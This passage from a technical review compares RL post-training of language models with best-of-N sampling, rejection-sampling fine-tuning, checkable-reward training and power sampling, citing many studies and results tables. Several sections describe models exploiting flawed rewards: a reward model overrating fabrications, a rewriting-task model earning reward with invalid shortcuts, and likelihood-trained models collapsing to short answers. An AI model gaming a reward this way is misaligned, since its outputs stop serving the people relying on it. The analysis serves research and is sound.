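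The drawback of the quantile rule is a noisier gradient. The rule's average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, so at $N = 64$ the variance of the gradient is roughly 32 times that of ordinary RL. Bagirov and colleagues make better use of each batch by crediting every response with the average maximum reward over all groups of $k$ responses that contain it. Suppose three programs pass 0%, 50% and 100% of their tests. With groups of two, their credits are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the program that passes half its tests gets the same credit as the one that passes none. Other researchers had already derived this estimator, and Bagirov and colleagues added a correction for reusing a batch after the policy has changed.

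### What the new objectives gained

Ousherovitch and Tewari compared their method with ordinary RL at equal N. On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved 35.8% of problems at least once in 32 samples after ordinary GRPO, and 40.0% after GRPO weighted for 16 samples. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is suggestive but uncertain.

The paper's clearest best-of-N result comes from a protein language model. The model had to write a sequence whose tendency to repel water complemented that of a given protein. The table shows the average highest reward.

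| Training | 1 sample | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 7.26 | 7.70 | 8.02 | 8.31 | 8.89 |
| Weighted for best-of-4 | 5.82 | 7.49 | 9.05 | 9.61 | 9.94 |

Four samples from the model trained for reranking gave better results than 32 from the model trained with ordinary RL. With a single sample, the model trained for reranking did much worse than the ordinary one, so ordinary RL would be better for a developer who later turns reranking off.

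RL training can improve single-sample results without lowering best-of-N results. Bagirov and colleagues trained with eight samples per problem and tested with up to 128. On the contest problems, their method raised the average share of tests passed from 31.7% to 37.0% with one sample, and from 71.0% to 71.8% with the best of 128. On a set of basic Python problems, the best-of-128 result rose from 61.9% to 71.0%, 3.7 points above the next-best method. These comparisons are with the original model and other methods designed to improve reranking, so they don't measure the gain over ordinary GRPO. On the contest problems, all four of those other methods scored below the original model at 128 samples.

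One of those competing methods was a simple version of the one in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024). It scored 70.2% in that comparison. The full method approximates the best-of-N policy with the exponential weighting $e^{cu}$ described earlier, where $u$ is a response's quantile among the current policy's own samples and $c$ grows with N. This weighting is smooth, so it can be differentiated during training, unlike a hard choice of the top response.

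*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that the supervised version raises the probability of expert answers and lowers the probability of answers that best-of-N already selects. The RL version can reward the selected answer using a different measure from the one used for reranking, so training can account for the reranker's mistakes. Chow and colleagues report better performance and more efficient use of inference compute. The models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones.

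Training for the maximum is riskier when one flawed reward model supplies both the training reward and the reranking score. In the earlier example of an overrated fabrication, ordinary RL gives the fabrication about twice as much credit as a response at the 99th percentile, while exact training for best-of-64 gives it more than ten times as much. Bagirov and colleagues used program tests as the reward, and Ousherovitch and Tewari used correct answers or a fixed formula, so their gains may not carry over to reward models trained on human comparisons.

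## Training the model on its own best samples

A developer can avoid the extra inference compute of best-of-N by training the model to imitate its own best responses. The trained model needs only one sample per query, so the break-even volume no longer matters. The remaining question is whether RL improves the model more than supervised learning on selected samples, given the same prompts and reward.

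### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning step by step

RFT repeats a short loop:

1. Draw $N$ responses to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model or a program that checks answers.
3. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt or, if answers are simply right or wrong, every correct one.
4. Train the model on the kept responses with the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$.
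5. Start again from the new model.

*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning, 2023) describes this loop as learning repeatedly from best-of-N policies. Taking the best of 4 twice is equivalent to taking the best of 16, so ten rounds that each copied best-of-4 perfectly would produce a best-of-1,048,576 policy with only 40 training samples per prompt. Its KL divergence from the base policy would be about 12.9 nats. In practice, each round gains less because fine-tuning copies the selected policy imperfectly. Repetition also raises the limit on how much more probable a rare response can become, to about a million times its starting probability after ten perfect rounds.

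In the earlier worked example with 7-billion-parameter models, drawing and scoring 16 responses takes 182 trillion FLOP, and training on the best one takes another 21 trillion. The total is a little more than three PPO episodes require, so the compute for the million-episode PPO run would cover RFT on about 310,000 prompts. *RAFT* also notes that because sampling and training are separate stages, the method needs less GPU memory than PPO, and developers can inspect the selected responses for signs of flaws in the reward model.

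The idea is slightly older than *RAFT*. STaR (2022) fine-tunes a model on the reasoning it generated that reached the right answer, restarting from the original model each round. Google DeepMind's ReST (2023) trains several times on each batch of samples, raising the score threshold each time. Meta used RFT alone for the early versions of its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, then applied PPO to a model that had already gone through RFT. The final model's improvement over its supervised starting point therefore can't all be attributed to RL.

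### Copying the best-of-N policy

RFT on the best of $N$ samples minimises the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy $\pi_N$ and the trained model in one direction. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, minimise a mixture of both directions:

$$(1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$$

The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the responses that best-of-N returns and is large if the model gives any of them too little probability. Its gradient is the supervised gradient on best-of-N samples, so this part is RFT. Used alone, it can leave the model's probability spread over too many responses.

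The backward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$, averages over the model's own responses and is large if the model often writes something that best-of-N would rarely return. Minimising it alone can narrow the model's range of responses too much. Its gradient is a policy gradient for a KL-penalised problem whose reward is the log quantile, $\log u$, and whose exact solution is best-of-N, so this part of BOND is RL with $\log u$ in place of the original reward.

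In a summarisation test with $\lambda = 0.5$, the model came close to best-of-N by both measures. Training on the forward KL alone raised the quantiles of the model's summaries less.

A large $N$ makes BOND compute-intensive, because each best-of-N sample takes $N$ draws, and it makes errors in the estimated quantiles matter more. Sessa and colleagues avoid a large $N$ by repeatedly training the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor, a second copy of the model that slowly follows the first. Their practical version, J-BOND, draws one response from the model and two from the anchor for each prompt. It trains the model on the better anchor response and gives the model's own response a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. A median response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\frac{1}{4}\log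 16 = \log \frac{1}{2}$, which is the log quantile it should receive.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, on Google's Gemma 7B. At a given KL, J-BOND reached a higher reward than REINFORCE did with any of the four KL penalties they tried. J-BOND's best checkpoint scored 54.2% on GSM8K, compared with 45.4% for the best REINFORCE checkpoint, and led by 0.8 to 4.6 points on three other benchmarks. Gemini also rated the chat quality of each model's answers against those of three outside models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and J-BOND's average score was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than REINFORCE's.

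J-BOND also drew three samples per prompt while REINFORCE drew two, and Sessa and colleagues don't report total training compute. Some of J-BOND's lead may come from its moving anchor, which the REINFORCE runs lacked, rather than from imitating best-of-N. In a separate test, a smoothly moving anchor gave the same reward as one updated every 50 steps, at a much lower KL.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. Their method uses PPO to minimise only the backward KL, so it differs from ordinary PPO mainly in its reward. In one test, they trained GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews, using several regularisation strengths for each method. They then looked at the Pareto front, the set of trained models that no other trained model beat on both quality and KL.

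| Share of the Pareto front | Reward against KL | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| PPO | 33% | 4% |
| DPO | 10% | 42% |
| BoNBoN | 7% | 4% |

PPO did much worse on win rate because it maximises average reward, while the variational method rewards only a response's rank. Plain best-of-N still beat every trained model, so training lost some of best-of-N's advantage. In a second test, on summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the variational method clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly tied with it at high ones.

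Amini and colleagues found that the training loop took as long as PPO's, but this excludes the sampling needed to estimate quantiles, so the comparison is at equal training time but not equal total compute. They drew 200 responses per prompt from the base model, or a million for the 5,000 film-review prompts. A developer can reuse these estimates in every tuning run, and 32 responses per prompt, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results.

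BoNBoN is a cheaper method that needs no RL loop. Gui and colleagues, who proved that best-of-N has a nearly optimal win rate for its KL, draw eight responses per prompt and train on the best and the worst. They found that training on the best alone gave only a marginal improvement, so they added a loss that compares the two. The best-of-N formula determines how far apart the two responses should move. On average, the gap between their log-probabilities should widen by

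$$(N-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

which is 18.2 nats at $N = 8$. This loss has a loophole, because the model can make both responses less probable as long as the worst one falls further. The probability then goes to other responses, which in practice were often very long. Keeping the supervised loss on the best response prevents this.

BoNBoN had a higher win rate than DPO and IPO at a given KL, but Gui and colleagues didn't compare it with RL. They suggest that the advantage others have found for sampling during training may be artificial. The film-review results don't support this, since BoNBoN had a much smaller share of the reward front than PPO.

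### GRPO against RFT on a counting task

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) compares RL with RFT, using a checker in place of a reward model. Each problem describes a chain of operations on a range of integers. One problem is to take the even numbers from 3 to 51 that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and find the median. The answer is a single integer, 652, which a program can check.

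Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter open model, by adjusting a small set of added weights. The RL method was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

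This suggests that GRPO's advantage might come from concentrating on problems of intermediate difficulty. If so, RFT could gain the same benefit from better-chosen prompts. Chaudhry tested this with three sets of prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model usually solved, and the mixed set had 100 problems of varied difficulty. The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

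RFT sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model in a single round, then trained on the correct ones for several epochs. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled eight new answers to each of eight prompts at every step, for 19,200 answers in total. Chaudhry tried nine settings of RFT on each prompt set but used a single GRPO recipe, mostly taken from an earlier paper, so RFT had the advantage of more tuning.

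The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three training runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) | Answers sampled, RFT / GRPO | Training GPU-hours, RFT / GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 19,200 / 19,200 | 21.3 / 15.5 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 19,200 / 19,200 | 7.0 / 27.1 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 14,016 / 19,200 | 5.9 / 25.1 |

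The study matched the number of samples on the easy and mixed sets but did not match compute. The GPU-hours for RFT exclude sampling, which all three RFT arms shared, while the GPU-hours for GRPO include it. GRPO used about four times as many training hours as RFT on the mixed and curated sets. On the easy set it used fewer and still scored 8.4 points higher, so extra training time is unlikely to explain its lead.

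Chaudhry registered the comparison on the curated set before any training, along with predictions and a criterion for success. The lead had to exceed twice the spread between training runs and have the same sign on a harder test set. GRPO met this criterion. The registered plan specified equal sampling budgets, but GRPO drew more samples on the curated set, the only set where the budgets differed. Chaudhry added the comparisons on the easy and mixed sets after seeing the test results. Since GRPO's lead was similar on all three sets, its extra samples on the curated set probably made little difference.

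The registered prediction was that curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on them than on the mixed set. Curation didn't help, though it may not have lowered the score either, since Chaudhry saw a change nearly as large, up to 2.3 points, when testing the same model on a different machine.

Answer length also complicates the comparison, because GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, and every truncated answer counted as wrong. GRPO is still 6.0 to 7.8 points ahead if all of RFT's truncated answers are counted as correct and all of GRPO's as wrong. On the harder test set, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, which is too many for a firm conclusion.

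One round of RFT barely changed accuracy, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its lead over the base model. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of RFT's 7,961 training samples, because RFT kept every correct answer and the base model rarely solved hard problems. Chaudhry suggests that limiting samples per prompt might narrow the gap, but didn't test this.

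After seeing the main results, Chaudhry added a three-round version of RFT on the curated prompts, drawing the samples for each later round from the newly trained model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, a gain of 3.2 points, or about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. This share is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points. The three-round version also took more training steps and used more samples.

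### Copying invalid steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026), RFT fell behind GRPO even though it drew fresh samples throughout training. The study first trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of string rewrites, using an artificial grammar so that every step could be checked. It then used either GRPO or RFT to train the model to reduce a string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens.

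On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", turning "bae" directly into "a" is a valid shortcut. But the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could also earn it with invalid shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues gave RFT and GRPO the same prompts, optimiser, KL penalty and group size of four. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. RFT explored enough to find some valid shortcuts, but it didn't separate them from invalid ones, which it used much more than GRPO did.

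They explain this by looking at what happens to a single feature, such as an invalid rewrite, within one group. Suppose $n$ of $G$ answers succeed, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then makes the feature more or less common according to the sign of

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The fraction of successes containing the rewrite minus the fraction of failures containing it is $\frac{1}{2} - 1 = -\frac{1}{2}$, so GRPO makes the rewrite less common. RFT trains only on the successes, half of which contain the rewrite.

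This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Over many samples, the rewrite would be rarer among successes than in the model's output overall, so training on successes would also make it less common. The comparison also measured the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, not accuracy with one sample. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, but they report no RFT run for that setup.

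### Fresh samples, failures or step size?

Under ideal conditions, there would be almost no gap to explain. For a right-or-wrong reward, Abdulsalam and colleagues write the policy gradient as

$$\nabla J = P(\text{correct}) \; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{correct}\big]$$

With unlimited samples and very small steps, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on fresh correct samples moves the model in the same direction as basic policy-gradient RL, and incorrect samples contribute nothing to that direction. In practice, RFT may do worse than RL because its samples are old, its batches are small and noisy, or its updates are too large.

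A third study, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), came much closer to these ideal conditions. Its training prompts came from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, and in each iteration both RFT and GRPO sampled four new answers to each of 1,024 prompts. The researchers tuned every method and also tested RAFT++, a version of RFT that reweights samples as the policy changes during an iteration and limits the size of each update as PPO does. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks with one sample per problem.

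| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 84% on Llama, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. Since GRPO and RFT sampled equally often, very little of the gain on these tasks required RL in the sense of learning from failures.

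The results for RAFT++ suggest that step size matters. Reweighting the samples without limiting the updates did worse than plain RFT, so the limit is essential. A badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation for Chaudhry's result. GRPO's learning rate was five times the one chosen for RFT on the curated set, but the tuning runs also tried RFT at GRPO's rate and at twice that rate, and neither gave better results.

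Fresh samples seem to help, but they are not always enough and not always needed. They brought RFT close to GRPO in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, but RFT levelled off in the rewriting task despite having them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a contrastive method trained only on the base model's own samples matched or exceeded RL on mathematics benchmarks with orders of magnitude less compute. The method changes the model only at points where its prediction of the next token is uncertain.

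Training on failures can help or hurt, depending on how it is done. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its answers became less varied. Loosening the upper limit on updates kept the answers more varied and improved later results, so a method can reduce this slowdown without learning from failures. REINFORCE, which penalised every wrong answer, did worse than plain RFT on Llama. The change that helped REINFORCE most was dropping prompts where every answer was wrong, since these push the model away from what it wrote without showing it anything better.

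Failures therefore seem most useful when the model also has a correct answer to the same prompt for comparison. GRPO makes this comparison automatically, which may matter more in Chaudhry's experiment, with at most 100 prompts, than with a pool of 860,000. Testing this would require running RFT on the counting task with new samples at every step, so that fresher samples couldn't explain any lead GRPO kept.

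## Tasks with checkable answers

A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run code against tests. RL on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These tasks allow the cleanest comparison between RL and sampling because, apart from mistakes in the checker, both methods optimise the gold reward. Extra samples can't make the selected answer worse, so $N$ doesn't need tuning, and researchers can measure quality without human judges.

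KL divergence and compute also become simple to calculate. Sampling until the checker accepts an answer is a case of the threshold rule discussed earlier, and it has the lowest KL divergence from the base policy of any policy that is always right. If the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, this method takes 100 draws on average and has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

Much of the evidence from tasks with checkable answers does not carry over to learned reward models. Best-of-N with a flawed reward model eventually gets worse as N grows, so a curve still rising at 256 samples with a perfect checker doesn't show how many samples can be used with a reward model before results decline. RL with a sound checker also avoids overoptimisation, so a long RLVR run may succeed where an equally long RLHF run would fail.

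Best-of-N needs a checker for every query, while RL needs one only during training. After deployment, a checker is often unavailable because someone who asks a mathematics question, for example, usually doesn't know the answer.

### Many attempts from the base model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they can already solve. They compared base and RL-trained models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

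The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened on every mathematics benchmark in the study, with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and with Llama-3.1-8B. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$ attempts. The pattern was the same for code and visual reasoning.

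A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base policy solves one problem 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. The base policy has the higher pass@k from nine attempts onwards, because the RL-trained policy can never solve the second problem.

A policy that maximized the RL objective wouldn't show this loss. With a right-or-wrong reward, the tilted policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which is at least 1, so its pass@k is at least as high as the base policy's at every $k$. But Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall even on the training problems, while pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so training must not have reached the optimum. One likely reason is that when the base policy solves a problem 2% of the time,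 eight samples contain no correct answer 85% of the time. GRPO then gets no training signal from that problem, while updates from other problems still change how the model answers it.

Six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, did about equally well. On held-out problems from the training source, each trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. The base model kept its advantage at large $k$ even when an RL-trained model was sampled at a temperature high enough to match the base model's entropy, so lower entropy explains only part of that advantage.

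Yue and colleagues also argue that RL-trained models use reasoning that the base model could already produce, since the base model assigns fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' answers. They checked these probabilities on only two problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, raised the whole pass@k curve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an RL method that improves both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then applies RL. The narrowing is therefore avoidable, but the teacher supplies information that neither plain RL nor sampling has, so part of the gain may be distillation.

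### Choosing without a perfect checker

Pass@k is best-of-N with a perfect selector. Yue and colleagues chose it because they wanted to measure what a model could solve, not how well a practical system would do. A base model's lead at $k = 256$ helps a user only if they can tell which of the 256 answers are right.

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the samples, so it needs no checker. Two studies, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), report enough data to compare it with perfect selection. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and AIME and HMMT are much harder competitions for school students.

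| Starting model and test | Base, 1 sample | Base, majority of 16 | Base, perfect choice from 16 | RL, 1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 58.3% | 66.3% | 87.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 38.2% | 49.3% | 76.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 29.5% | 37.8% | 45.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 27.6% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 32.2% |
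| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HMMT 2025 | 9.4% | 12.2% | 21.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 19.3% |

The first five rows come from Mittal and colleagues and the last from Zhang and colleagues. In every row, 16 base samples beat one RL sample with a perfect selector but lose to it with majority voting, though sometimes narrowly. Voting recovers 93% of RL's gain in the first row but only 39% on HMMT, where the base model's most common answer is rarely correct.

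Voting over the base model's samples achieves much of the apparent gain from RL in these studies. But with voting over 16 samples for both models, the RL-trained model still scores 6 to 9 points higher in all six rows.

Another weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. Guessing may help base models more than RL-trained models, because base models' answers vary more. In 16 attempts, the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, and the RL-trained model gave 8.0.

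Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems and the RL-trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, but the AIME sample is very small. The results on code are stronger evidence, since passing a full set of tests by luck is hard.

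Common benchmarks may also be too easy to show an RL advantage at large $k$. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) notes that existing base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts, which leaves almost no new problems for an RL-trained model to solve.

### Equal attempts are not equal compute

Comparing models at the same $k$ ignores how long their answers are. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GRPO training doubled the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. These are their pass@k results for the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

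| Attempts | Base | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

When both models get the same number of attempts, the base model catches up with the RL model at 256 attempts. When both use the same number of tokens, the base model gets two attempts for each RL attempt and catches up much earlier. Its 128 attempts solve 52.5% of problems, compared with 51.9% for the RL model's 64. With twice that budget, the base model solves 61.6% and the RL model 57.1%.

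RL is still far more efficient when the sampling budget is small. The base model needs about four attempts and a perfect checker to match one attempt by the RL model, and those four attempts use about twice as many tokens as the single RL attempt. Without the checker, a majority vote among 16 base model answers is less accurate than a single RL answer.

These figures exclude training. The RL run sampled about 471,000 answers, enough for 3,900 attempts at each of the 120 test problems, not counting the compute used for weight updates. The research convention described earlier would therefore strongly favour the base model.

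### Sampling without any reward

If RL mostly makes good answers that the base model already gives more frequent, a cleverer way of sampling might achieve the same thing without a checker or any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the base policy's probability for each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

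$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^\alpha = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(\alpha-1)\log \pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is a tilted policy whose reward is the base model's log-probability, with $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect but works one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one completion with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. Sampling from the power distribution at $\alpha = 2$ gives A 57% of the time, because $0.4^2$ is larger than $3 \times 0.2^2$. Sampling at the corresponding low temperature gives A only 31% of the time, because the first token is chosen using only its own probabilities, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

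Nobody can compute the power distribution for all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method:

1. Extend the answer by a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the answer so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Replace the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with the probability below, where $q$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other.
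4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten proposals, then add the next block.

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi_0(y' \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{\pi_0(y \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

For answers of about 679 tokens, the average in the mathematics test, this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as plain sampling. The multiple grows in proportion to answer length if the block size stays the same.

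Later studies used this method or variants of it. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with one final answer per problem. "Cautious decoding" means greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and sampling at a temperature of 0.25 in the other studies that report it. The last row, from *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026), gives results for a faster sampler called Power-SMC.

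| Study and model | Plain sampling | Cautious decoding | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Mittal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.3% | – | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| Mittal and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.2% | – | 46.3% | 51.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
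| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Talwar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 39.0% | 63.1% | 70.6% | – |

Karan and Du conclude that power sampling nearly matches RL on mathematics and can beat it elsewhere. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO by 3.6 and 6.1 points with the two Qwen models. It led by 59.8 points with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, but that result is much less informative because the RL run failed, cutting the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Karan and Du also trained the GRPO models only on mathematics, which puts RL at a disadvantage on code.

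Power sampling did much worse on competition problems. Mittal and colleagues found that it scored below plain sampling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct: 27.6% against 29.5% on AIME 2024, 24.4% against 27.6% on AIME 2025, and 6.9% against 9.4% on HMMT. RL improved all three scores by 4.6 to 11.4 points. Zhang and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on AIME and found no consistent gain over greedy decoding with either. Power sampling scored 6 to 14 points below RL in their tests.

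### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A low temperature alone accounts for 77% of power sampling's gain over plain sampling in the first row of the table, 62% in the second and 76% in the last. Zhang and colleagues ran their plain sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline already had some of this benefit. The three studies that compare power sampling with low-temperature or greedy decoding agree fairly well about what it adds, with gains between 1.5 and 8 points on MATH-500.

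The strength of the RL run also matters. Karan and Du used GRPO on the MATH training problems, and average answer length rose only from 600 tokens to 671. Zhang and colleagues trained for longer on a larger set of problems, and the median training answer grew from 521 tokens to 3,917. Power sampling came within 4 points of RL for the Qwen models in the first study and fell about 10 points short in the second. The studies also used different base models, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the training.

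Output limits could explain some of the failure on AIME. Karan and Du allowed 3,072 tokens and Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192, but both split the maximum length into 16 blocks with ten proposals each, so Zhang and colleagues made fewer proposals per token. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1% and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is often very probable, so a method that favours probable answers may favour it too.

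Problem difficulty is probably more important. Sharpening helps if correct answers are already more probable than wrong ones, which is more plausible when the base model solves half the problems than when it solves a tenth. Majority voting weakens on hard problems for the same reason.

Mittal and colleagues found that power sampling is worse than plain sampling, but this may be due more to a fault in their sampler than to sharpening. With $\alpha = 1$, the power distribution is the base policy, so accuracy should match plain sampling. Their sampler instead scored 22.4% on AIME 2024 and 16.0% on AIME 2025, which is 7.1 and 11.6 points below plain sampling. Raising $\alpha$ to 4 improved both scores. Still, the results from Zhang and colleagues also give little reason to expect much from sharpening on AIME.

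### Likelihood as a proxy reward

Because the power distribution is a tilted policy, its reward can be overoptimised like any other. Mittal and colleagues showed this by using RL to maximise the base model's log-probability. The training reward rose steadily, while accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, MATH-500 accuracy fell from 63.5% to 19.6% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 40.9% to 1.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

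This happens because the most probable answers tend to be very short. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. When Mittal and colleagues trained on answers of fixed length, the Qwen model finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

Power sampling seems to avoid this collapse because it never gets close to its target, the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues found that several samplers behave like a search for probable text rather than accurate sampling from that distribution. Power-SMC keeps a population of partial answers and periodically copies the ones with the most weight. In one test with 64 partial answers, the effective number of partial answers fell to about eight within 64 tokens.

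They then replaced the sampler with a simple form of best-of-N, which generates 16 answers in parallel at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable partial answers and copies them to get back to 16. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, this scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. Ordinary best-of-16, which chooses the complete answer with the highest average log-probability per token, scored 67.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all three scored about 77%.

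Periodic copying did not help on GPQA Diamond, where Power-SMC scored below low-temperature decoding with all three models and ordinary best-of-16 matched or beat it. Talwar and colleagues limited answers to 1,564 tokens and included no RL-trained model, so their experiment shows that best-of-N can replace power sampling on fairly short problems but does not test whether it can replace RL.

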